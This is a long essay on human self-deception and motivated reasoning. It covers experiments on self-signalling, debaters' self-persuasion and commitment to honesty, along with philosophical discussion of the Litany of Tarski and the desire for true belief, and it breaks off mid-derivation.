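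In a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, people acted in ways that produced good news about themselves. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear, then heard that a person's tolerance of cold after exercise could reveal an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that a bad heart increases tolerance, and others that it reduces it. After a minute on an exercise bike, most participants' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although this couldn't improve anyone's heart. A significant minority later admitted trying to influence the result. These people were pessimistic about their hearts, as the model predicts for someone who recognizes her own motive.

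### Guessing the gender of Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to produce self-deception repeatedly, at a cost to the participants, in a task unrelated to their self-esteem. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. Answers that matched the majority view of an earlier group counted as correct and earned $0.02 each. The students never learned which answers were correct, so these first classifications recorded their honest impressions.

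The students then saw the same characters in a new order. This time they had to guess whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classify it afterwards. They earned $0.02 for each correct guess and each correct classification. A $40 bonus went to the three people with the most accurate classifications in one group, and to the three with the most accurate guesses in the other.

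Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks slightly female. Calling it male won't make her guess correct, since the earlier group has already settled the answer, and it will probably lose her the $0.02 for classifying. But it lets her think that she guessed well. In a simplified version of the model, she calls the character male if

c(m − f) + λaD > 0

Here m and f are the probabilities of male and female according to her deep belief, c is the reward for a correct classification, and a is the reward for a correct guess. D is how much more likely "male" seems to her after she has said "male" than after she has said "female". With c = a = 2, λ = 0.4 and D = 0.5, she says "male" whenever m is above 0.40, while the threshold for honest reporting is 0.50. If the bonus for guessing raises a to 6, her threshold falls to 0.20.

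The table shows how often each pattern occurred. Each row also includes its mirror image, with male and female exchanged.

| First classification | Guess | Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | Male | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Male | Female | Male | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Male | Female | Female | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Male | Male | Female | 11.7% | 8.6% |

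The third row may reflect self-deception, because people changed their classification of the character's gender to match their guess. But people also change their minds for no particular reason, and the last row shows how often they did so when it made their guess look wrong. The gap between these two rows is the measure of self-deception. It was 6.6 points with the bonus for classifying and 14.8 points with the bonus for guessing.

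People who have just pressed the "female" key might be more likely to press it again, even if they have no wish for that answer to be true. This could explain why both groups leaned towards their guesses, but it less easily explains why the lean was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on guessing. Perhaps that bonus made people remember their guesses better. Some students may also have partly assumed that their classification would decide whether the guess counted, like the participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments who thought their answers affected their losses.

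The bias reduced accuracy, which fell from 66.2% in the first round to 62.8% in the second among the 30 students who showed it most strongly. Students with a moderate bias classified in line with their guesses about 63% of the time and became more confident after doing so, but those with the strongest bias did it 76% of the time and didn't become more confident. They may have suspected their own bias, since nobody can expect to guess three out of four coin tosses correctly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec see this as the ritual kind of self-deception, though they didn't measure awareness directly.

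### Fifteen minutes on one side

People usually argue for things they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changes their beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this problem because organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and filled in a private survey just before they spoke.

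Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true. For the motion "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, it would help the proposing side. The debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, where their own skill had no effect. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a prize of €5 to €50. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

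| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity choice (nine steps) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

At the start of the competition, before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups did not differ in their factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes of preparation created a gap of about 7 points, or roughly 3.5 points for each side. The gap in these beliefs between debaters whose politics suited the motion and those whose politics didn't was smaller, at 4.6 points, although the debaters were mostly liberal. The two sides' charity choices showed a statistically significant gap only after the debate.

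None of the gaps between the two sides changed by a statistically significant amount after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, although the debaters could then list about 25% more of those arguments. At the two online competitions, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, after the debaters had argued other motions. The gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

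Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The gap in factual beliefs stayed about the same, and the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which could be due to chance. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but experience made no difference to their confidence in their side.

The debaters may have persuaded themselves by looking harder for arguments on their own side. On average they thought of almost one more argument for that side than for the other, and they seem not to have allowed for this uneven search. But the researchers estimate that this explains 44% of the gap in confidence and only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs.

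These effects are modest. Schwardmann and colleagues put them at about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that the laboratory figures may be too high because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose topics that divide people.

### Excuses without an audience

All this shows that expecting or preparing to persuade people can change what a person believes, but not that motivated reasoning evolved for that purpose. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Wentworth accepts that the persuasion theory fits some cases. Suppose he has promised to collect his partner at six but stays two more hours because he is enjoying a conversation. If he can convince himself that this was reasonable, he will find it easier to convince his partner.

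The persuasion theory fits less well with the excuses Wentworth makes to himself for playing Civ. One commenter replied that he does have an audience inside his head, because one part of his mind uses his reasoning to convince the rest. But this is closer to Wentworth's own model of two competing planners than to a theory about persuading other people. A defender of the theory could say instead that a habit that evolved for use in company also operates in private, or that Wentworth is preparing for somebody to ask why he is tired. Wentworth answers replies like these by saying that nobody would have predicted the Civ case from the theory beforehand.

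His other counterexample, the person who won't apologise even when it would benefit her, is harder for the theory to explain because she has an audience and her self-deception isn't convincing them. The best reply is probably that a trait can evolve if it helps on average. Admitting fault may once have led to severe punishment, and von Hippel and Trivers claim that self-deceivers suffer less retribution. But this reply needs evidence about how often denial worked and how much harm it did to the person when it failed. Without that evidence, the same reply would explain away almost any case in which self-deception fails.

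The Munich experiment allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of case. Even people who expected no interview overestimated their chances, by 7.8 points in the original experiment and 4.4 in the repeat. Expecting an interview added another 4.2 and 6.4 points, respectively. Much of the overconfidence therefore didn't depend on expecting a listener. Some of it may have come from misjudging how well other people had done, and a defender of the theory could attribute the rest to habit. Still, persuasion seems to be only one of several sources of inflated beliefs.

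Self-signalling can explain solitary excuses more directly, since the person who makes the excuse also hears it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest a different purpose for the split in the mind. A day's work on a dissertation barely changes the chance of finishing it, so a person needs a way to reward herself for progress long before she knows the result. If one part of her mind gives the reward by judging her actions as an outsider would, her feelings and intentions can't distort the judgment so easily. Self-deception is then a by-product, because she can earn the reward by saying the right thing.

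Self-persuasion could also be a by-product of arguing. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people evolved to produce one-sided arguments because these persuade others, and the arguments then happen to persuade the speaker too. For von Hippel and Trivers, the speaker's false belief is itself useful. Schwardmann and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish between these theories, but they did check whether belief helps. Some debaters happened to be assigned a side whose convenient facts they already believed, and adjudicators gave them slightly higher scores, though the difference was only marginally significant.

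Wentworth adds, partly as a joke, that "motivated reasoning is secretly good for you" is just what a motivated reasoner would like to hear. He recommends giving such arguments somewhat less weight without dismissing them.

### When sincerity stops being evidence

Suppose 100 students tell their supervisor that they will probably finish by June. The evidence supports 40 of them, 30 know that it doesn't support them, and 30 have persuaded themselves that it does. If the supervisor could detect every lie, she would disbelieve the 30 liars, and the evidence would support 40 of the 70 students she believed, or 57%. But if the liars had also persuaded themselves, she would detect no lies and believe all 100 students, so the evidence would support only 40% of those she believed, the same as if she couldn't detect lies at all.

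Listening for a steady voice and a ready answer can still help to catch liars, but it doesn't show whether a sincere student has good evidence. Knowing what the student has had to argue, and to whom, is more useful for that. The adjudicators at the online debates knew only the motion, the survey questions and which side each debater was on. They predicted that the two sides would differ by 10.5 points on the facts, and the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right. Correcting an individual is harder, because the gap varied greatly between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while on a few others there was hardly any.

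## The Litany of Tarski and the limits of wanting the truth

Listeners can't easily tell a well-founded belief from one that the speaker has talked herself into, so the speaker has to do much of the correcting. People recite the Litany of Tarski to remind themselves that they would rather believe the truth than what suits them. The student's version would be:

> If I will finish by June, I desire to believe that I will finish by June.
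>
> If I will not finish by June, I desire to believe that I will not finish by June.
>
> Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the rationality website LessWrong, presents the litany in *The Meditation on Curiosity* as a way to restore curiosity. His example is a locked box that may contain a diamond. Someone tense about the box may dwell on how wonderful a diamond would be. Yudkowsky recites the litany instead, rewording it for each question.

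After the recitation, Yudkowsky tells the reader to imagine that the box is empty, and to think about how it would help to believe this and hurt to believe that the box held a diamond. The student would picture herself in July with two chapters still to write. She would have kept her flat if she had expected this, but if she had expected to finish, she would have given notice and might have nowhere to live.

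Some people also recite the litany together at solstice gatherings. According to Secular Solstice's *Litany of Tarski*, they start with harmless statements such as "The sky is blue" and work up to "I should abandon my plans" or "We are all going to die". One version applies the litany to itself, and in it they wish to recite the litany only if reciting it helps.

### The link to Tarski

According to LessWrong, the name refers to Alfred Tarski, who sought to define truth. Tarski, a logician, required a definition of truth to imply every sentence of this form:

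"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The litany has a similar shape, with a fact on one side and a belief about it on the other. But it doesn't follow from Tarski's schema, which includes nothing about belief or desire. A patient who would rather not know about her illness can agree that "I am ill" is true if and only if she is ill, and still want to believe that she is well. To derive the litany, she would need the further premise that she wants to believe whatever is true.

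Christian Piller argues in *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth* that this premise doesn't follow from the fact that a belief is correct only if it is true, because a standard of correctness doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to meet it. A right shoe belongs on the right foot, but if his children would love to see him wear it on the left, he might well do so. He usually wears his shoes correctly because he wants to walk comfortably and look normal. Similarly, he thinks people need true beliefs because they want to act well, which requires an accurate picture of their situation. If he is right, the second half of Yudkowsky's practice matters more than it seems to, because thinking about the harm a false belief would do gives a person a reason for the desire she has just recited.

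### Wanting the diamond and wanting to know

A person can badly want the diamond and still recite the litany sincerely. Suppose the diamond is worth £5,000. If she believes it is in the box, she buys a safe for £100. If she doesn't, she leaves the box on a shelf, where theft costs her £200 on average if there is a diamond and nothing if there isn't.

| In the box | What she believes | Value to her |
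|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | £4,900 |
| Diamond | No diamond | £4,800 |
| No diamond | No diamond | £0 |
| No diamond | Diamond | −£100 |

Whatever is in the box, she is £100 better off with the true belief. She would also much rather the box held a diamond and she was wrong about it than that it was empty and she was right. These preferences don't conflict, because her belief doesn't affect what is in the box.

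Piller gives the same ranking for a patient waiting for a test result. She would most like to be healthy and know it, then to be healthy but think she is ill, then to be ill and know it, and least of all to be ill but think she is healthy. Some people would reverse the last two because they would rather live with an illusion. Piller says that such a person has given up her concern for truth for the sake of a pleasant belief, though he doesn't claim that this is always unreasonable.

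Anticipatory utility can have the same effect on the owner of the box. If believing in the diamond gives her pleasure worth £150, then believing in it falsely is worth £50 to her, while correctly believing that the box is empty is still worth nothing. So if the box is empty, she doesn't want to believe that it is. When she recites the litany, she makes a false statement about her desires, and repeating it won't make it true unless doing so changes what she wants.

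### Where the "if" belongs

Read literally, each line of the litany has the form "if X, then I desire to believe X", so she has one desire if there is a diamond in the box and a different one if there isn't. If she could tell which desire she had, she could find out about the diamond without opening the box, which is absurd.

The more sensible reading is "I desire that I believe X if X". This is a single desire for her belief to match the contents of the box. She has it whatever the box contains, and she can know she has it while the box is still locked.

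Neither reading tells the student what to believe in the meantime. Her evidence supports a probability of 0.40, but the litany mentions only believing that she will finish and believing that she won't. If she wants whichever belief is true, she in effect wants to assign a probability of 1 or 0, and her evidence doesn't justify either. For beliefs that come in degrees, a better version might be "If the evidence supports 0.40, I desire to believe it to degree 0.40", which is less memorable but which she can act on before June.

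### Wanting a fatal diagnosis

The sensible reading leads to a puzzle that Piller and another philosopher, Chase Wrenn, discovered independently. Philosophers usually say that someone who is interested in truth wants to believe things if they are true and only if they are true. Both conditions seem necessary, because a person could satisfy the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing.

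Wrenn shows in *A Puzzle About Desire* that the words "only if" cause trouble. Suppose a patient believes, on good evidence, that her illness is fatal.

1. She wants to believe this only if it is true. In other words, she wants it to be the case that if she believes her illness is fatal, it is fatal.
2. She knows that she believes it.
3. Someone who wants "if A, then B", and knows that A is true, should want B.
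4. So she should want her illness to be fatal.
5. But she wholeheartedly wants it not to be fatal, and a rational person doesn't wholeheartedly want two contradictory things.

Together with the other steps, the third step implies that an ideally rational person never wants the world to be different from how she believes it is. Wrenn's baseball fan, for example, could not wish that the Yankees weren't losing while believing that they were. The step looks harmless in other cases. In one example, Piller wants John to get a job if Jim doesn't, so when he hears that the committee has eliminated Jim, he hopes John gets it.

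The litany leads to the same wish as step 1, although it doesn't contain the words "only if". Its second line expresses the wish that if the illness isn't fatal, the patient will believe that it isn't. If she is consistent, she won't also believe that it is. So she wants this to be true: if the illness isn't fatal, she doesn't believe it is. In standard logic, this is equivalent to "if I believe it is fatal, it is fatal".

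Denying that people always know what they believe does little to avoid the argument, which would still apply to every patient who does know.

Another option is to reject the third step. Suppose I want you to file for bankruptcy only if you can't pay your bills, and I learn that you have filed. It would be strange if I now had to hope that you can't pay. Wrenn answers that I can give up my original desire instead, so the example doesn't refute the rule. This may be a good defence of the rule, but it does little to help someone who relies on the litany. A patient could likewise stop wanting only true beliefs about her health when the news is bad, which is just when she needs the litany.

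Piller doubts that the patient has even a weak desire for her belief to be true, outweighed by a much stronger desire to be well. If he expects rain and it rains, the rain isn't slightly better because he expected it. Wrenn finds a different problem in decision theory, the standard mathematical treatment of desires that come in degrees. The theory measures how much a person wants something by how much better she expects things to be if it is true than if it is false, and it calculates these expectations from her own probabilities. If she is completely certain that she is in agony, she assigns zero probability to being free of it. The formula then requires dividing by zero, so the theory gives no number for how much she wants the pain to stop.

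Piller concludes that the desire to believe things only if they are true, which he calls wanting to be right, isn't part of an interest in truth. A scientist who has spent her life defending a theory may hope that a crucial experiment will confirm it, but if she were interested in the truth, she would hope only that the experiment was reliable. Wanting to be right would also give people a reason to interfere with the outcome. A student who had predicted that she would miss her June deadline could make the prediction come true by not writing, and Piller thinks it would be cheating to do so in the name of truth.

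In his view, a person interested in truth wants to believe things if they are true, and wants not to hold contradictory beliefs. To prevent the puzzle from returning, he needs an "if" that can't be reversed as it was in the argument about the litany. He suggests Robert Stalnaker's, under which "if my illness is fatal, I believe it is" is about what the patient believes in the fatal-illness situation most like the real one. The reversed sentence is about a different situation, so she can want one sentence to be true without wanting the other to be.

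Wrenn objects that Piller treats false beliefs as bad only indirectly, because the person who holds one has missed a truth or contradicted herself. A false belief is worse than no belief, just as a losing bet is worse than no bet. If the box is empty, someone who believes it contains the diamond and someone with no opinion have both missed the truth, but only the first has made a mistake. The first person wastes £100 on a safe, while the second might do nothing and lose nothing.

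Wrenn's own solution is that wanting something means preferring how things would be with it to how they would be without it, among the possibilities relevant at the time. When the patient wishes she weren't dying, she compares being ill with being well. When she wants a true belief, she takes the state of her health as given and compares the beliefs she might have about it. She doesn't combine the two comparisons, so she never has to want the illness. Wrenn admits that this theory is undeveloped. For instance, it is unclear whether the relevant possibilities are those that matter to the patient or to whoever is describing her desires.

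Under both solutions, the litany keeps its ordinary meaning. The patient can want to believe she is dying if she is dying, and still hope the doctors are wrong.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The patient can take her health as given because her beliefs about it don't change the diagnosis. But some beliefs change the facts they are about. William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if she believes she can. Suppose that if she confidently puts her chance at 0.9, it is 0.9, but if she doubts herself and puts it at 0.1, her nerves reduce it to 0.1.

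Either belief is accurate, and a test of accuracy can't separate them because the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. Sincerely reciting "If I will make the leap, I desire to believe that I will make the leap" doesn't help her choose between confidence and doubt. Her wish to survive gives her a reason to prefer confidence, and here she can follow that wish without losing accuracy.

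She may still be unable to become confident. If she is frightened now, her fear is part of her evidence, and that evidence supports 0.1, so reasoning from it would not make her confident. She would need some other way to change her state, such as remembering earlier leaps or listening to a calm companion.

Optimism usually has a weaker effect on the facts. Suppose that the student works a little harder when she is hopeful, so that raising her belief by 0.10 raises her real chance of finishing by 0.02:

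p = 0.40 + 0.2(b − 0.40)

If she believes 0.80, her real chance is 0.48. Her optimism has raised it by 0.08, but her belief is 0.32 too high. The only belief that matches the chance it produces is 0.40. Unlike the climber, she has to choose between an accurate belief and a slightly better chance of finishing. If she means the litany, she will choose the accurate belief and give up the extra 0.08.

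### Looking without learning

Even if the student sincerely prefers the truth about June, she may not look for it. Yudkowsky warns in the same essay that someone who questions her beliefs out of duty wants to have investigated rather than to investigate. She thinks of a few objections, answers them, and stops when she feels she has done enough. This is motivated stopping, rewarded by what Yudkowsky calls a "warm glow". He adds that her final probability will be high enough to justify the plans she already had, but not so high that other people find it incredible.

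Reciting the litany might itself make people feel good about themselves. If Mijović-Prelec and Prelec are right that people treat their own statements as news about themselves, then "I desire to believe the truth" is flattering news that anyone can get without checking anything. Reciting it with friends at a solstice may also earn approval. This is speculation, but a student who recites the litany without opening her log may feel that she has faced the facts, even though she has learned nothing about June.

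Yudkowsky thinks a curious person looks where her belief is most likely to change. The student knows that she wrote one chapter in three weeks in February, so she would learn little by thinking about it again. She would learn more by checking the dates of the chapter that took all autumn.

He also recommends thinking about a rule of probability, that nobody can expect new evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average. If the student is at 0.40 and thinks there is a 90% chance that her log will raise her to 0.43, she must also expect a large fall in the remaining cases, to 0.13, because

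0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.40

If she expects to feel more hopeful whatever the log shows, she has already decided how to read it.

Yudkowsky concedes that people can't will themselves to be curious, any more than they can will a cold foot to feel warm, and that sometimes they have only a vow to investigate. He therefore advises them to watch for any real interest that arises during a dutiful investigation, and to pay special attention to possibilities they flinch from.

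When people do look at the evidence, they may use it to defend what they already think. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Such a person might honestly say that she had considered the other side more carefully than her own. The experiments concern prior beliefs, so they don't show that a wish caused the bias. But the student could easily treat her log the same way, spending an hour explaining why the autumn chapter was exceptional and accepting the February one at a glance.

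Van Fraassen (1985) argues in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* that this problem has no complete solution. A man who suspects that he has deceived himself may look more closely, weigh the evidence again and imagine other explanations. But people deceive themselves by the same means, when they choose what to notice, how to weigh it and what to imagine. Even "I was deceiving myself" can be a convenient conclusion. A man who has lost a woman he loved may feel better if he decides he never really wanted her back.

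Van Fraassen thinks that a person can't coherently say "I am now deceiving myself about this, in this particular way", because she would already have to see the matter differently to say it. She can say it about her past self, and other people can say it about her. This suggests that the student should show her log to a colleague who doesn't care about June rather than spend another evening examining her own motives.

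Evidence can also fail to change a belief without any motive. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), Anna Salamon points out that a mind with limited processing can't update every belief after each new piece of evidence, so some beliefs that should change won't. The student might learn that her second reader will be away in May, note it in her calendar, and never consider what it means for June. Wanting the truth about June would help only if it led her to ask what else she knew that was relevant to the date.

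### An accurate belief can stay private

Suppose the litany works perfectly and the student's belief falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Her supervisor still smiles at high numbers. If the reward and the penalty for exaggerating haven't changed, the report formula predicts that she will add the same 0.30 as before and say 0.70. The litany has cut her overshoot only from 0.40 to 0.30.

The litany doesn't address what the student tells other people. A reader commenting on *a dialogue on doublethink*, a LessWrong discussion, made the same distinction between having correct beliefs and telling people about them. The commenter could lie without guilt to avoid hostility, but noted that some people have to profess a belief in public and feel terrible when they lie. The more clearly these people see the truth, the more it hurts to say what others demand, and the more they gain by coming to believe what they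 profess. The student's supervisor doesn't put her in that position. The litany could do these people little good unless they changed who is listening or what happens to those who give the wrong answer.

### Asking people to be fair

Psychologists have compared two instructions that roughly match the two halves of Yudkowsky's practice. Telling someone to be fair and unbiased gives her an aim, as reciting the litany does, while telling her to consider the opposite gives her something specific to think about, like the empty box.

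Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested both in two experiments with 150 participants altogether. One was about how people evaluate new evidence on social issues, which they often interpret to suit their existing view. The other was about how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for signs that it is right. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the opposite. They gave others no such instruction but used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a further group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

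In both experiments, asking participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. The request to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so it should have worked at least as well if participants had merely been trying to please them. Lord and colleagues suggest instead that people are biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe. If so, a person who tries to be fair may believe she has succeeded because nothing on the other side has occurred to her.

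This fits Kunda's suggestion that a wish may only determine which question people ask. To consider the opposite, the student would assume that she had missed June and ask what had gone wrong. She can do this without becoming less hopeful or knowing that she is biased. Considering the opposite should help less when the evidence is limited, as with Engelmann and colleagues' striped patches, where raising the prizes for accuracy had little effect.

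Later research extended the method to a bias that need not involve a wish. People's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just considered, which is called anchoring. If somebody asks the student whether she needs more or less than two months, her own estimate may end up near two months. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler et al., 2000) proposed that anchoring occurs because information consistent with the number comes to mind more easily, and that considering the opposite compensates for this. This supports the general method, but it doesn't repeat the 1984 experiments, so it can't show how well their results hold up.

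Timing may matter as well. In *Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases*, Ingriselli (2015) found that people judged defendants less guilty when instructions meant to reduce bias against black defendants came before the evidence than when they came after it. A lower judgment of guilt isn't necessarily more accurate. But if the order has a similar effect on other judgments, the student should think about missing June before she opens her log, because after reading it she may already have explained away what it shows about the autumn.

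No published trial seems to have tested the litany itself. These experiments give some reason to expect more from picturing the empty box than from reciting the words, but nobody has compared the two. Researchers could do so cheaply with a task like Engelmann and colleagues' coloured dots, where people lose money if one colour is in the majority and can count the dots if they want to be sure. They could randomly assign participants to recite the litany, to picture the unwelcome colour and what a wrong answer would cost, to do both, or to do neither. If the litany works as Yudkowsky hopes, people who recite it should count more often and make fewer mistakes about the unwelcome colour. If they report a stronger desire for the truth but don't count any more often, they have gained only the good feeling of wanting the truth.

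### The case for useful false beliefs

The argument so far assumes that people are better off with accurate beliefs. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Nate Soares argued that some false beliefs are worth having because people can't directly control their motivation. While studying, he told himself that his willpower never runs out, although he believed that it does. This often kept him going when he was tired. He found that "My willpower does not deplete" worked better for him than "My willpower is not depleted yet", even though it was further from the truth.

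Soares kept such beliefs in what he called compartments. He never fully believed them, but he could act as if he did, and he checked them against his real beliefs to keep them from spreading. In another compartment, he was 100% sure that he could understand any idea, while outside it he thought this only moderately likely.

He has since disowned the essay, and says in a note at the top that readers can get all the same benefits without compromising the accuracy of their beliefs. Some of his own examples support this. He recommended using harmless things as placebos, such as drinking water to feel better, arguing that placebos work even when people know what they are. If that is true, nobody needs a false belief to benefit from one. Another example is an aspiring rock star who makes better music when she loves it for its own sake than when she practises to become famous. She has changed what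 she enjoys and need not believe anything false.

It is also unclear whether Soares held false beliefs at all. The LessWrong Wiki's *Litany of Tarski* summarises an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Self-Deception* that deceiving oneself is harder than it seems, and that people who think they have done it may only believe that they hold the false belief. Soares knew all along that his willpower was limited. In the terms used for the student, his b may have stayed accurate while he repeated a motivating sentence to himself. If so, his method is compatible with the litany, as long as he can tell the belief from the sentence when something depends on the difference. A runner who fails to do this, and convinces herself that her ankle doesn't hurt, may keep running on a sprain.

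A stronger case concerns people who already have one false belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore described a man who wrongly believes his train is safe, but misses it because his watch is slow. The train crashes, so his mistake about the time saves his life. *the dangers of a little knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a moral version. Some people wrongly think that one person's vote or pollution makes no difference. Such a person might behave better if she also wrongly believed that she has a duty to join in whatever her group achieves together.

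These examples show that correcting a single belief can do harm, but they don't help anyone choose which false beliefs to hold. The man on the platform could see that his slow watch was useful only if he knew about the crash, and then he wouldn't need it. The voter would do better still if she understood what her vote can do. But if she won't change her mind about that, correcting only her second error may make her less likely to vote.

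### Does an honest bargainer lose?

Bargaining gives us another argument against wanting the truth. If most people sincerely overrate their own side, someone who sees both sides fairly may ask for less and get less.

Suppose the student and her landlord disagree about her £1,000 deposit. If they can't settle, an adjudicator will decide, and on average will award her £500. Adjudication will cost each of them £50. If both know this, she will accept anything above £450 and he will pay anything up to £550. Assume they settle halfway, at £500.

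| Her estimate of the award | His estimate of the award | Least she accepts | Most he pays | Result for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | £450 | £550 | Settles at £500 |
| £540 | £500 | £490 | £550 | Settles at £520 |
| £650 | £500 | £600 | £550 | No deal; £450 on average |
| £560 | £440 | £510 | £490 | No deal; £450 on average |

A small bias earns her £20, but a large one costs her £50 because she rejects every offer the landlord is willing to make. If both are biased by £60, they also fail to agree, and both lose. The argument therefore depends on her bias being small and on the landlord not being biased too, and she can't adjust a bias she doesn't know she has.

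She could keep her accurate estimate and claim that she won't take less than £490. But she might feel bad about lying, or do it unconvincingly, and according to von Hippel and Trivers's theory she would be more persuasive if she believed it. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, though, this advantage was small.

Her reputation also matters if she will deal with the same people again. A waiter who recommends the cheaper wine because it is better earns less on that bottle, but his customers may trust him more and leave larger tips. People also dislike being manipulated and watch for it, whether or not the manipulator is sincere. These reasons for accuracy are strongest in long relationships and weakest in a single dispute with a landlord she will never see again.

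Even there, she can keep her bargaining separate from her belief by asking a friend to argue for her. The friend may come to believe the claim, as Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters did, and may then persuade her too, so she should write down her own estimate of £500 before they talk.

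## Commitments that remove the chance to distort

The student should write down her £500 before she hears her friend's arguments, because she may no longer believe it afterwards. Her answer about June may change too. Ten days before the meeting, she may fully intend to tell her supervisor 0.50. In the office, with the smile seconds away, she says 0.80, though she has learned nothing new about her thesis.

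The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained such reversals by the way people value rewards that are still some time off. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

value = A/(1 + hD)

where h measures the person's impatience. Suppose h is 1. The smile is worth 6, and she gets it as soon as she answers. An honest answer would get her a realistic timetable, which is worth 10 but takes her supervisor three days to draw up.

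| When she compares them | Smile | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the meeting | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Three and a half days before | 6/4.5 = 1.33 | 10/7.5 = 1.33 |
| In the meeting | 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

She prefers the timetable until three and a half days before the meeting, and the smile from then on.

The reversal depends on the shape of her discount curve. If she discounted by a fixed 20% a day, the timetable would be worth 10 × 0.8³ = 5.12 in the meeting, which is less than the smile. Ten days earlier, both values would be smaller by the same proportion, so she would prefer the smile then too. At 10% a day, she would prefer the timetable throughout. Either way, she would have no reason to restrict her later self.

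With the hyperbolic curve, she has a reason to commit herself in advance, but she has to do it early, because by the day before the meeting she would no longer want to. A week before the meeting, she could email her supervisor her 0.50, with a request to use that number and not ask again. If the supervisor agrees, the student has made a hard commitment, a step taken in advance that makes later distortion impossible.

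The email restricts only her report. It prevents her from adding the 0.30, but her belief still exceeds the evidence by 0.10. To reduce that gap, she would have to restrict an earlier step, either the evidence she collects or the rule she uses to draw a conclusion from it.

### Declaring a hand first

Ojima and Ikeda (2025), in *Commitment To Honesty*, tested whether people cheat less when they can give up the chance to cheat. In November 2021, 2,077 adults in Japan played rock-paper-scissors online against a computer. In an ordinary round, participants thought of a hand, saw the computer's hand on the next screen, and then reported their own, which nobody could check. A win paid 60 points, worth about ¥6, a tie paid half as much, and a loss paid nothing. Over the 18 paid rounds, someone who always claimed to have won earned about ¥108, or roughly a dollar, while an honest player could expect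 half of that.

In other rounds, participants could report their hand before they saw the computer's, but they couldn't change that report later. They read only that they could answer now or on the next page. The message didn't mention honesty, so it was hardly a moral reminder.

Ojima and Ikeda randomly divided participants into three groups. Group A never had the option, Group B had it in every round, and Group C had it in nine of the 18 rounds, in a partly random order. Honest players should win a third of the time.

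| Group | Participants | Reported wins |
|---|---|---|
| A, no option | 524 | 46.7% |
| B, option in every round | 528 | 38.1% |
| C, rounds without the option | 1,025 | about 44.6% |
| C, rounds with the option | the same 1,025 | 41.4% |

Group A reported wins 13.4 percentage points more often than it should have, and Group B 4.8 points more often. Ojima and Ikeda estimate from these two groups alone that the option reduced cheating by about 64%. People in Group C reported wins 3.2 points less often when they had the option than when they didn't, which cut their excess wins by about 28%.

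The excess understates how common cheating was, because a player who has won has no reason to lie. If cheaters always claimed a win, about 20% of Group A and 7% of Group B were cheating. Participants reported ties and losses about equally often, which suggests that few settled for turning a loss into a tie. In this they seem to have differed from the students in Zurich who lied about a die but claimed only four francs.

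### Why a tempted person might commit

Ojima and Ikeda explain their result with a temptation model that builds on work by Gul and Pesendorfer and by Noor. Its main assumption is that resisting a temptation lowers a person's utility even when she succeeds. The loss is the most tempting gain available minus the gain she takes.

They simplify the game to a coin toss. Suppose the player has bet on heads. If the coin lands tails, she can lie and say that she bet on tails. Guilt from lying makes her worse off by 1. If she stays honest, resisting the temptation of the prize makes her worse off by γ, which the researchers call her greediness. So without the option, she lies if γ is greater than 1.

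With the option, she decides before the toss, when both the guilt and the prize are still ahead of her. She discounts the later guilt by δ and the later temptation by β, both between 0 and 1. Let the chance that she loses the toss be 1 − p. A greedy player, with γ above 1, compares these two costs:

cost of committing = (1 − p)βγ

cost of not committing = (1 − p)δ

The first is the prize she gives up the chance to claim, and the second is the guilt she will feel when she lies. The chance of losing appears in both, so it cancels. She commits if δ is greater than βγ, or in other words if

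δ/β > γ

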